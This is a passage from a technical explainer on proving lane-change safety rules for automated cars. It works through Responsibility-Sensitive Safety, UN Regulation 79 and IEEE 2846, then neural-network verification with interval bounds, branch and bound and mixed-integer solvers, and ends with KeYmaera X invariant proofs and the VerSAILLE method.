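| Other drivers keep within known limits of speed and acceleration | A neighbour swerves into the ego vehicle, or arrives from behind too fast |
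| The starting state is safe | The cars collide before any steering command can take effect |

Tyre grip matters because it limits how quickly a car can stop moving sideways. A car moving left at speed u that slows its sideways movement at a rate b travels another u²/(2b) to the left before that movement stops. At 1 metre per second and a rate of 0.8 metres per second squared, this distance is about 0.6 metres. If ice reduces the rate to 0.2, the distance is 2.5 metres, which is more than the 1.7-metre gap between two cars in the middle of adjacent lanes.

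The last assumption is easy to overlook because most proofs begin with the car parked or well away from traffic. But a driver can switch on an automated system halfway through a lane change. If the neighbouring car is then 0.2 metres away and the gap is closing at 1 metre per second, the software has a fifth of a second to prevent a collision.

### A margin for error and delay

An engineer can deal with limited errors and delays by raising the threshold. Suppose the reported distance is wrong by at most 0.5 metres, the measurements are at most 0.2 seconds old, and the cars approach each other sideways at no more than 1 metre per second. The gap can shrink by 0.2 metres during the delay, so a true gap of 5 metres may appear as anything up to

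5 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.7 metres

The software therefore has to apply the rule whenever the reported distance is 5.7 metres or less. A car approaching from behind at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres in the same 0.2 seconds, which raises the threshold to 8.5 metres. The larger threshold also restricts the ego vehicle unnecessarily, since a car reported at 5.7 metres may be 6.2 metres away.

Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) explain in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* that proofs usually include the delay in the model of the car, and allow for measurement error by holding for every trace of positions that stays close to the measured one.

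A larger safety margin cannot make up for failing to detect a vehicle. The reported distance is then infinite or belongs to another vehicle further away, so raising the threshold from 5.7 to 10 metres may make no difference. Engineers can only make such misses rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving, and they want at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. If each subsystem has a 1 in 30,000 chance of a dangerous miss in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. But spray from a lorry could blind a camera and a lidar at the same time, so their failures may not be independent.

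### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to state precise assumptions about other drivers is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They started from the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car could not drive in traffic if it had to prepare for the worst that anyone could do, so RSS lets it assume that others behave reasonably, and defines "reasonably" with numbers. RSS is meant to guarantee that the car never causes an accident, but the car could still be in one that someone else causes.

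RSS replaces the fixed 5 metres with a gap that depends on how fast the cars are approaching each other. Let u be the ego vehicle's speed to the left, as before, and let w be the left-hand neighbour's speed to the right, so that each is positive when that car moves towards the other. The calculation assumes the worst case the model allows, in which each car accelerates towards the other at a rate a for a response time ρ, then brakes sideways at a rate b until it stops moving sideways. A buffer μ must remain between them at the end.

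During the response time, the ego vehicle moves uρ + aρ²/2 to the left, and its sideways speed rises to u + aρ. While braking, it moves a further (u + aρ)²/(2b). Its total movement is therefore

D(u) = uρ + aρ²/2 + (u + aρ)²/(2b)

The same reasoning gives D(w) for the neighbour, and the safe gap is

μ + D(u) + D(w)

This is the paper's formula with the signs changed, because the paper's sideways axis is positive to the right. The paper also sets D(u) + D(w) to zero if the sum is negative.

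For example, suppose the response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 0.2 metres per second squared, the braking is 0.8 metres per second squared and the buffer is 0.1 metres. If neither car is moving sideways at first, each can move 0.1 metres during the response time and 0.025 metres while braking, so the safe gap is 0.1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.35 metres. If both are drifting towards each other at 1 metre per second, each can move 1.1 metres during the response time and 0.9 metres while braking, so the safe gap is 0.1 + 2 + 2 = 4.1 metres.

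| Ego vehicle's speed to the left (m/s) | Neighbour's speed to the right (m/s) | Safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.9 |

With these values, the 5-metre rule is stricter than necessary in the first four rows and too lenient in the last. When two cars are centred in their lanes, 1.7 metres apart, and the neighbour holds steady, RSS allows the ego vehicle to move left at up to 0.78 metres per second, whereas the 5-metre rule limits it to 0.1.

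When one car is moving away, the printed formula errs on the safe side by giving a larger gap than the paper's own definition requires. If the neighbour moves left at 1 metre per second and the ego vehicle follows at the same speed, the formula gives a safe gap of 1.6 metres. The definition requires only 0.8 metres, because the neighbour keeps moving away while it brakes. The formula counts that movement with the wrong sign.

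A small sideways gap is dangerous only if the cars are also close along the road, so RSS has a second formula for the safe distance between a car and the one behind it. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes more gently. In the earlier example, a car approaches from behind at 35 metres per second while the ego vehicle drives at 20. With a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car, the safe distance is about 182 metres. The cars are far too close when they are 20 metres apart along the road, so RSS requires a safe sideways gap as well. The ego vehicle has to stop its lane change while there is still room, even though the 5-metre rule does not yet apply.

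When both distances become unsafe, each car must make a *proper response*, as defined in RSS. If the sideways gap was the last to become unsafe, each car may keep accelerating sideways within the limit a for the response time. It must then brake sideways, and once it has stopped moving sideways it may not move towards the other car again. No car can hold its sideways speed at exactly zero, so under RSS the speed counts as zero if the car returns to its position before straying more than half the buffer μ to either side. With a buffer of 0.1 metres, a wobble of 4 centimetres is acceptable, but a steady drift of 0.1 metres per second exceeds the allowed 5 centimetres after half a second. This definition therefore also rules out the slow collision after 17 seconds.

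The proof goes forward in time for each pair of cars, which start at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, both cars begin the proper response at that moment. The safe distance was chosen to leave enough room for this response, so they stop approaching each other before they touch. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, there are no collisions. If another driver does not respond properly, the ego vehicle must also take evasive action when it can do so without endangering anyone else.

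### Criticisms of the model

Some critics object that RSS protects carmakers from blame more than it protects people from collisions. If a careless driver hits a car, its passenger is hurt just as badly whether or not the software complied with RSS. The usual reply is that a stronger guarantee is impossible. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is neither meaningful nor possible. This reply is convincing when the ego vehicle is surrounded by other cars, but less so when it could easily have left more room, which RSS does not require as long as the gap is safe by its formula.

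Roohi and colleagues criticise the original proofs because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote them by hand and in some cases only sketched them. When Roohi's group restated the basic rules more exactly, they found several problems and inconsistencies. They could not state the properties in any of the nine automatic verification tools they examined. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers part of this criticism with a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. That proof covers distances along the road, whereas the 5-metre rule depends mainly on the sideways formula. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that RSS consists of equations of motion without a logical statement of the rules, so nobody can derive the rules' consequences by logic alone. It supplies a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

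A more practical objection concerns perception. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues say that a monitor that can overrule the main software should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when there is real danger, and prevent collisions across a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that an RSS monitor can do the last two only by relying on the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, may brake too late to avoid the collision.

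Their alternative is to make the main software supply evidence for each action. To drive straight ahead, it has to submit lidar points that cover the width and height of the lane densely enough, each digitally signed by the sensor. Each point shows that a beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor only has to check the signatures, distances and coverage, so it doesn't need to recognise a car or filter out snowflakes. The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow. For the 5-metre rule, the software could submit points showing that the space on the left is empty before it steers left. The monitor would still depend on the lidar being accurate, and a fast car could be about to enter the empty space.

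The safe gap of 0.35 metres also assumes that a neighbour accelerates sideways at no more than 0.2 metres per second squared during the response time. If the neighbour accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it can move 1.1 metres before it stops moving sideways. Using the higher figure for both cars would raise the safe gap to 2.35 metres, even when neither is initially moving sideways. Two cars side by side in 3.5-metre lanes are 1.7 metres apart, so RSS would then treat ordinary motorway driving as dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values.

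### IEEE 2846 and the behaviour of other drivers

IEEE, an engineering body that publishes technical standards, addressed part of this problem in 2022 with the standard IEEE 2846. IEEE's working group says the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a set of driving scenarios. Developers must take these assumptions into account in any model they use to keep the car safe, but the standard does not require them to use RSS.

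Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard by defining scenarios, identifying which aspects of other road users' motion mattered for safety in each, and expressing the assumptions as limits on that motion. For a car on the left, these limits could include its maximum speed to the right and its maximum sideways acceleration, which are w and a in the RSS formula.

A developer still has to justify the values used for the assumptions. In 2024, IEEE published separate guidance on finding and validating these values or ranges. IEEE 2846 also excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, so it covers only the sixth row of the table of assumptions.

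### The lane-change distance in UN Regulation No. 79

Regulators have already chosen values for one manoeuvre that the 5-metre rule restricts. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering equipment, including driver-assistance systems that change lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. Such a system must not begin to cross the lane marking if the situation is "critical". A situation is critical if a vehicle approaching in the target lane would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared to stay far enough behind. The calculation assumes that its driver starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, and "far enough" means the distance that the lane-changing car travels in one second. The critical distance is

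S = (v_rear − v_ego) × 0.4 + (v_rear − v_ego)² / (2 × 3) + v_ego × 1

The first term is how much the gap shrinks before the other driver brakes, the second is how much it shrinks during braking, and the third is the gap that must remain. If the ego vehicle travels at 100 km/h and the other car approaches at 130 km/h, the terms are 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 metres, which add up to about 43 metres.

The critical distance is 63.5 metres for the car that approaches at 35 metres per second while the ego vehicle drives at 20, so the regulation would forbid the lane change that the 5-metre rule allowed. RSS gave 182 metres for the same two cars, mainly because its formula allows for the ego vehicle braking hard just after it moves over, while the UN formula assumes that the ego vehicle keeps its speed. RSS would rule out many lane changes that the regulation permits.

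The regulation also links the assumption about other drivers to sensor range. The system must be able to detect vehicles behind it in the next lane up to at least 55 metres away. A system with exactly that range may normally change lanes only above about 85 km/h, because at lower speeds a car approaching at 130 km/h could be too close by the time the sensors detect it. The system may change lanes at lower speeds if it has already detected a vehicle in the target lane and there is enough room according to the formula.

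The formula never uses an approach speed above 130 km/h, even if the other car is faster. On a motorway without a speed limit, a car could approach at 200 km/h while the ego vehicle travels at 100. The formula would give 168 metres with the true speed, but the regulation requires only 43. Manufacturers, however, have complained that the formula is too strict. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulations, records a proposal to let each manufacturer use its own formula, on the grounds that the existing one requires gaps that are rare in some traffic.

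These numbers also depend on a human driver. The indicator must be on for at least three seconds before the car starts to cross the marking, which makes a 0.4-second reaction time more reasonable for the driver behind. The system must also check that its own driver is holding the wheel. A later UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, states that such systems are not designed for every situation and that the driver is expected to stay in control. Developers of a robotaxi cannot make that assumption because nobody is at the wheel.

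### When the rule conflicts with another

With a vehicle near on each side, the ego vehicle can obey both the 5-metre rule and its mirror image by following its lane. If the neighbour on the left then drifts closer, moving right would break the mirror rule, but braking breaks neither. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to avoid contradictions in the same way. Each neighbouring car limits the ego vehicle's acceleration in some direction, and the ego vehicle follows the strictest limit. They warn that this would stop working if the rules also required a car to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, because the car might have to slow down for one braking in front at the same time.

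A harder case is an emergency in which steering left does less harm than obeying the rule. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second when it detects a pallet 12 metres ahead, sticking out into the right side of its lane. Another car is 4 metres to the left. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stays in its lane, it hits the pallet at 5.7 metres per second, or about 21 km/h. To avoid the pallet without braking, it has to move a metre to the left within 0.8 seconds, which takes a sideways acceleration of about 3.1 metres per second squared. It then moves about another metre left before its sideways motion stops. The gap to the other car falls from 4 metres to 2, and nobody is hurt, but the ego vehicle has broken the 5-metre rule.

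With the values used above, RSS would not allow this swerve, because it limits sideways acceleration to 0.2 metres per second squared even in evasive manoeuvres. Regulation No. 79 would not allow it either. An emergency steering system must not take the car across a lane marking, and where there is no marking it may move the car sideways by at most 0.75 metres. Both restrictions reduce the risk that a car avoids one collision by causing another, for instance with a motorcycle that its sensors missed. In this example, they would prevent the car from avoiding a collision.

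### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues resolve such conflicts with a *rulebook*, a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and higher the worse the violation. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. They used the method on the cars of nuTonomy, the developer of automated taxis where they worked.

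The score for the 5-metre rule could be the distance the ego vehicle moves left while another vehicle is within 5 metres. The swerve scores 2 and staying in the lane scores 0. If a rule against collisions is scored by impact speed, the swerve scores 0 and staying in the lane scores 5.7. The car swerves if the collision rule ranks higher, but brakes and hits the pallet if the 5-metre rule does. The planner compares the scores one rule at a time, so it does not have to weigh metres against metres per second, whereas the satisfaction margin combined metres and radians. Engineers can still combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and the result then depends on the weights.

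A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Censi and colleagues describe a car that has to pass a stationary vehicle and can either stay in its lane or leave more room. If neither lane keeping nor clearance ranks above the other, both paths are acceptable and the developer may choose. In their experiments, the car crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher and passed closer to the vehicle, within its lane, when lane keeping ranked higher.

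In another of their experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. One was in the opposite lane, and the other was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it could not avoid a collision. When the planner ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When the planner ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, following the same principle of responsibility as RSS, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

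Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, set after public debate, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, so that engineers do not make such choices alone. Their own cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

Ranking the rules also changes what an engineer can prove. If the 5-metre rule ranks below the collision rule, the formula G( d ≤ 5 → u ≤ 0.1 ) is no longer true of the car, because the car will sometimes break the 5-metre rule to avoid a collision. The engineer can instead try to prove that the car breaks the rule only when every path that obeys it does worse on a higher-priority rule. That is much harder to check, because it requires predicting what would have happened on paths the car did not take.

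### "Proveably safe", modulo assumptions

David Manheim argues in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* that engineers could combine proofs and assumptions of this kind into a guarantee for a whole car. He was answering critics who think proofs are useless in the messy physical world. His proposal has three layers. The bottom layer is a verified operating-system kernel, whose developers have proved that errors such as buffer overflows and deadlocks cannot occur. The middle layer is ordinary reliability engineering, which estimates how often the sensors fail. The top layer is RSS, which defines what the car must do to avoid causing accidents.

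Manheim accepts that nobody can fully verify the neural network that drives the car. One of his solutions is to put a simpler, verified program between the network and the controls to block any action that breaks the RSS rules. The network may still drive badly in ways the rules allow. For the 5-metre rule, this program could be as short as the line of hand-written code that sets a positive steering angle to zero, but with a limit on sideways speed instead of the angle, and 5.7 metres instead of 5.

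The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected that the approach works for known hazards, but that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". The perception system would have to correctly estimate its uncertainty about things it has never encountered, and he believes nobody can guarantee that. He added that the car must predict the movements of toddlers, deer and new kinds of personal transport, as well as those of other drivers. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim agreed and changed his title.

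A second critic thought the original essay claimed far too much. Manheim had written that if all cars followed RSS, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. The critic replied that the road might be more slippery than the software estimated, or the software might misread the lane layout even with perfect sensor data. In his view, RSS proves that no accidents happen in a simplified world, and the difficult part is getting from that world to a real road. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who step out illegally and for events such as lightning strikes. He maintained that slippery roads are a matter for conventional safety engineering, and that no car, human-driven or automated, can be safe from everything others do.

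It can also be hard to say who caused a crash. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city could have salted but did not. RSS avoids the question by defining responsibility as a failure to make the proper response. This definition does not always give a clear answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible for an accident when something hides one road user from another. A court might also disagree with the model when it does assign responsibility.

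The two sides disagree more about where the danger lies than about the proof. Nobody in the discussion doubts that a short program can limit sideways speed whenever the reported distance is 5.7 metres or less. Manheim counts that as real progress because it removes accidents caused by the network's own bad decisions. His critics reply that most of the risk is in the assumptions, such as whether the software has detected the motorcycle and whether the tyres will grip. Another commenter doubted that the verified program could work at all, expecting it either to restrict the car so much that it drives badly or to allow actions that nobody can prove safe. Manheim answered that RSS needs only a simple distance formula for changing lanes and a speed limit for most other driving. That is a fair answer for ordinary lane changes, but the pallet example shows the drawback of a simple limit in an emergency.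 The lidar evidence that Chow and colleagues require is an example of the progress Dietterich has in mind, because it requires trusting only the sensor rather than the whole perception system.

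## Proving the rule for a network that reads distances and speeds

A short program that blocks dangerous steering commands works with any network, however badly the network drives. If the network's inputs are measured distances and speeds, an engineer can also try to prove that it never gives such a command in the first place. The 5-metre rule then becomes an *input-output property*:

for every input with 0 ≤ g ≤ 5 and all other inputs within their ranges, δ ≤ 0

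Here g is the gap on the left, in metres, as the network receives it. The operator G is no longer needed because a network without memory always gives the same output for the same input. If the property holds for every input in the set, it holds at every moment of every drive whose inputs stay in that set.

The set of inputs is a *box*, because each input has its own lower and upper limit. The box is a rectangle when there are two inputs, and it has 84 dimensions for Cheng and colleagues' highway network, which has 84 inputs. Choosing the limits takes judgement, because a box that is too small leaves out situations the car will meet. If the box is too large, it includes impossible situations, such as a neighbouring vehicle that is 2 metres away according to one input and absent according to another, and the proof may then fail on an input that no road could produce.

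### A network with two inputs

A toy network with two neurons is enough to show how a verifier works. Let e be the ego vehicle's offset from its lane centre, from −1 to 1 metre and positive to the left, and let ReLU(x) stand for max(0, x). The steering angle in radians is:

δ = 0.1·ReLU(−e) − 0.05·ReLU(5 − g)

The first term steers left by 0.1 radians for each metre the car is to the right of its lane centre. When a vehicle on the left is closer than 5 metres, the second term steers right by 0.05 radians for each metre short of 5.

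The simplest way to check the rule is to compute *interval bounds*. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works out the lowest and highest value of everything calculated from them.

| Quantity | g from 0 to 5 | g from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(−e) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(5 − g) | 0 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| δ | −0.25 to 0.1 | −0.25 to 0 |

For gaps from 0 to 3 metres, the upper bound on δ is 0.1 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0. The network therefore never steers left in that range, which proves the rule.

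For gaps from 0 to 5 metres, the upper bound is 0.1. The network may still obey the rule, because interval bounds can be too pessimistic. The verifier can check by running the network on the input that produced the bound, g = 5 and e = −1. The output is 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees to the left, so this input is a counterexample.

The network steers left whenever g > 5 + 2e. These inputs form a triangle covering a tenth of the box, so a tester who tried ten inputs at random would miss it about 35 per cent of the time.

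### Case splits and constraint solving

The interval bounds were exact in this example because each input appears in only one term. Real networks use each input many times, which makes the bounds looser. Suppose an engineer adds a neuron that limits how sharply the car returns to its lane centre:

δ = 0.1·ReLU(−e) − 0.1·ReLU(−e − 0.5) − 0.05·ReLU(5 − g)

Once the car is more than half a metre to the right of centre, the new neuron cancels any further increase in the first term, so the first two terms together never exceed 0.05. For gaps from 0 to 4 metres, the last term is at most −0.05, so the rule holds. But interval bounds give an upper limit of 0.1 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.05, which is too high to prove the rule. The output can't reach that value, because e would have to be −1 in the first term and at least −0.5 in the second.

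A verifier can solve this by splitting it into two cases, one for each branch of the new neuron. If e is −0.5 or less, the neuron outputs its sum, and the first two terms become 0.1(−e) − 0.1(−e − 0.5) = 0.05. If e is greater than −0.5, the neuron outputs zero and the first term is below 0.05. In both cases δ is at most 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, which completes the proof.

*Branch and bound* repeats this process. The verifier splits on a neuron, computes new bounds for each case, discards the cases where the bounds prove the rule, and splits the rest again. In the worst case it must examine every combination of branches, but with good bounds it can usually discard most of them early. The neuron ReLU(5 − g) never needs a split here, because 5 − g is positive throughout the range.

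Another approach is to hand the whole network to a constraint solver. The engineer gives each neuron an output variable y and a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. For ReLU(−e), with e between −1 and 1, the constraints are:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ −e,  y ≤ a,  y ≤ −e + 1 − a

The constraints force y to equal −e if a is 1 and zero if a is 0. Every constraint is linear except the requirement that a is a whole number, so this is a *mixed-integer* problem, for which industrial solvers already exist. A solver finds that the largest δ the original toy network can produce with a gap of up to 5 metres is 0.1, at g = 5 and e = −1.

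The best current verifiers combine these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning program, α,β-CROWN. It carries linear formulas through the network instead of plain intervals, uses graphics processors for speed, and adds branch and bound. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer constraints.

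Competitors receive each property as a set of conditions that a counterexample must meet. For the toy network, these would be 0 ≤ g ≤ 5, −1 ≤ e ≤ 1 and δ > 0. A verifier proves the rule by showing that no input meets all the conditions. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

Even with these penalties, rounding can make it unclear which answer is correct. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the input conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the property covers gaps up to 3 metres and the tolerance is 0.0001. One verifier could correctly prove the property for the toy network, and another could return the counterexample g = 3.0001 and e = −1, where the network steers left by 0.000005 radians. Both answers would count as correct. The 2026 rules therefore require the input to meet its conditions exactly. They still allow a small tolerance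 on the output, because two programs that run the same network can round differently.

### Is the network or the rule at fault?

In the toy network's counterexample, the ego vehicle is a metre to the right of its lane centre. If it is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3.5 metres wide, its right side is 15 centimetres over the lane marking. The other vehicle is 5 metres away, so a careful driver would steer gently back towards the centre. The fault is in the rule, which forbids any steering to the left, including this harmless correction.

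The network has a worse fault, which the rule does not catch. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle of its lane and its neighbour is in the middle of the next one, 1.7 metres away. The network then steers right by 0.05 × 3.3 = 0.165 radians, or more than 9 degrees. At walking pace this would turn the car in a circle with a radius of about 17 metres, and at 20 metres per second it would make the car skid. This situation is within the range where the verifier proved that the network obeys the rule.

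An engineer could repair the rule by applying it only when the car is at or to the left of its lane centre:

g ≤ 5 ∧ e ≥ 0 → δ ≤ 0

The first term of the network is then zero, so the proof succeeds for the full 5 metres. But this version would allow a car 10 centimetres to the right of centre to steer hard left. The engineer would need a second property that limits steering to the right, and the toy network would fail it.

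The engineer could also reduce the distance in the rule to 3 metres, since the verifier has already proved that version. This is legitimate if the engineer claims only a 3-metre rule and uses a monitor to cover gaps between 3 and 5 metres. But the verifier's result is the same whether someone changed the distance because 3 metres is safe or because the proof failed at 5.

### The highway network of 2017

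Cheng and colleagues used mixed-integer constraints to check their highway network in 2017. Their abstract gives the mirror image of the 5-metre rule, that the network must never suggest moving right when a vehicle is on the right, but they report results for the left. They trained networks of several sizes on the same data and used a solver to find the largest leftward velocity each could suggest with a vehicle on the left. The sizes in the table presumably give the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.

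| Size | Largest velocity to the left (m/s) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | not found before the time limit | – |

None of the five networks with a result would meet the limit of 0.1 metres per second in the improved 5-metre rule. With a limit of 1 metre per second, only the two smallest would pass. A car that followed the 4 × 25 network's suggestion of 2.11 metres per second would close a gap of 1.7 metres in 0.8 seconds.

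For the largest network, the team proved in about three hours that the suggested velocity never exceeds 3 metres per second. This is easier than finding the exact maximum because the solver can stop as soon as its upper bound falls below 3. The guarantee is weak, since at 3 metres per second the car would close the same gap in less than 0.6 seconds.

The running times are now mainly of historical interest. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that specialised verifiers can handle some networks with millions of neurons. But the number of neurons alone does not determine how hard a proof is. In Cheng's table, the 4 × 25 network took much less time than the smaller 4 × 20 network. The size of the box also matters. A typical competition task is to prove local robustness, the property that small changes to one input change the output only a little. The 5-metre rule covers a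 far larger set of inputs, because it applies to every speed, road condition and arrangement of traffic in which a vehicle is near on the left.

### From one decision to a whole drive

An input-output proof covers each decision separately, and a series of decisions that each satisfy the property can still end in a collision. Several papers verified input-output properties of networks for ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other, but later work found flight paths on which these networks still led to near mid-air collisions, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) report in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The 5-metre rule has the same weakness because it permits a slow drift into the neighbouring vehicle.

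One remedy is to calculate, step by step, every position the car could reach. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, calls this the dominant automated approach, but notes that it covers only a fixed number of steps and slows rapidly as that number grows. Teuber and colleagues add that its guarantees usually last for seconds, but a car's safety should not depend on how long the trip is.

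To prove the rule for a drive of any length, engineers use an *invariant*, a condition that is true when the drive starts and that every control cycle preserves. The condition is therefore true at the start of every cycle.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the idea with a deliberately unrealistic car that can change its speed instantly. Their example is easy to turn sideways. Suppose the ego vehicle chooses a new leftward speed u at least every T seconds and its neighbour stays in place. The invariant is that the gap is above zero, and the network has to satisfy:

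g > 0 → g − T·u > 0

If T is half a second and the gap is 1.7 metres, the network may choose any speed below 3.4 metres per second. The permitted speed falls as the gap shrinks. A steady drift of 0.1 metres per second breaks the condition when the gap reaches 5 centimetres, so the slow collision that the 5-metre rule allows cannot happen. A real car moving sideways at 3.4 metres per second could not stop in time, so a realistic invariant has to leave room for it to slow down.

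### A collision-freedom proof for one lane

Prebet and colleagues then prove a more realistic result, for a published case study of a car on a highway. The case study covers a single straight lane with another car ahead or behind. The network controls only the ego vehicle's acceleration, not its steering, so the proof does not establish the 5-metre rule. A proof about steering could follow the same steps.

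When the ego vehicle is behind, the invariant requires that the cars do not overlap and that the ego vehicle would still stop in time if both cars braked now. Let x be a car's position along the road, v its speed and L the length of a car. The ego vehicle can always brake at a rate of at least b, and the front car never brakes harder than B. The second requirement is:

x_ego + v_ego²/(2b) + L < x_front + v_front²/(2B)

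As in RSS, the calculation assumes the worst the front car could do. The ego vehicle must also leave enough room for the time until its next decision, when it can start to brake. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, both brake at 5 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle can accelerate at the same rate, and up to 1 second passes between decisions. The permitted actions then depend on the gap between the bumpers:

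| Action | Gap must be more than | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 m | Both cars need 40 m to stop |
| Keep the same speed | 20 m | The ego vehicle travels 20 m before it can brake |
| Accelerate | 45 m | It travels 22.5 m, and its higher speed adds 22.5 m to its braking distance |

The collision-freedom theorem states that if the invariant holds at the start and the ego vehicle takes only permitted actions, the cars never collide, however long the drive. The time between decisions and the braking force may both vary within the assumed limits. KeYmaera X checks each main part of the proof in about 15 seconds. A matching theorem covers a car approaching from behind.

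The theorem requires the network to choose a permitted action for every input that satisfies the invariant. The network scores braking, keeping the same speed and accelerating, and the car carries out the highest-scoring action. A network that meets this requirement therefore never scores "accelerate" highest at a gap of 30 metres in the example above.

The network also receives data on up to three more cars. The team assumed that each car ahead was slower than the one in front of it, so the traffic was spreading out.

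### What the verifier found

The network failed the check. The verifier NCubeV took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of counterexamples, and the team ran a simulation from a representative input in each region. In 538 simulations, the car controlled by the network hit the car in front while that car was driving normally, and braking could have prevented all of these crashes. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the number of crashes rose to 3,593.

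The researchers traced this to the network's training, because cars in the simulator rarely brake hard and the network had little chance to learn how to respond. The researchers then trained a smaller network in a simulator where cars started emergency stops far more often. The smaller network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with the car in front braking. But NCubeV still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with the car in front braking.

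The team started these simulations from situations in which it already knew that the network chose a forbidden action, so the counts are not crash rates, and the second network's higher counts do not show that it drives worse than the first. However, the counts show how little the 1,000 clean test runs had established about situations they did not include.

On its own, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs that started from safe states with the front car braking hard. The team then added a monitor, based on the same condition, that replaced any forbidden action with braking, and there were no crashes. There were also none with a *shield*, which picks the permitted action that the network scores highest.

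### The specification and the simulator disagree

Some of the trouble came from differences between the case study's written specification and the simulator supplied with it. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's supplied configuration it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. "Brake" would therefore make a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 accelerate to 15. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to that car, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks with direct control of acceleration.

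The simulator still differed from the specification in other ways. The specification allows the ego vehicle's brakes to deliver less than their full force, but in the simulator they always worked perfectly. The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the specified range.

Some simulation results appeared to contradict the theorem. With the retrained network, the team found 181 crashes in normal traffic and 40 with a braking front car that happened even when the ego vehicle made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator moves the cars in small jumps instead of continuously, and they disappeared with smaller jumps. In almost all of these cases, however, the network's own choice of action still caused a crash.

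Prebet and colleagues treat their model as correct and the simulator as wrong, but admit that this is not always justified. They relied on the written specification to decide which was right, and other projects may not have one. For the 5-metre rule, "steer left by 2 degrees" could similarly mean a wheel angle in the proof and a change of target lane position in the simulator.

### VerSAILLE

The highway proof uses a general method called VerSAILLE, which Teuber and colleagues developed to connect proofs about a moving vehicle with proofs about a network. It starts with a *control envelope*, a description of all the actions a controller may take in each situation. An engineer proves that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for an unlimited time, without mentioning a network. Software then turns the envelope into a formula that compares the situation with the chosen action,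 and the network has to satisfy:

invariant → action within the envelope

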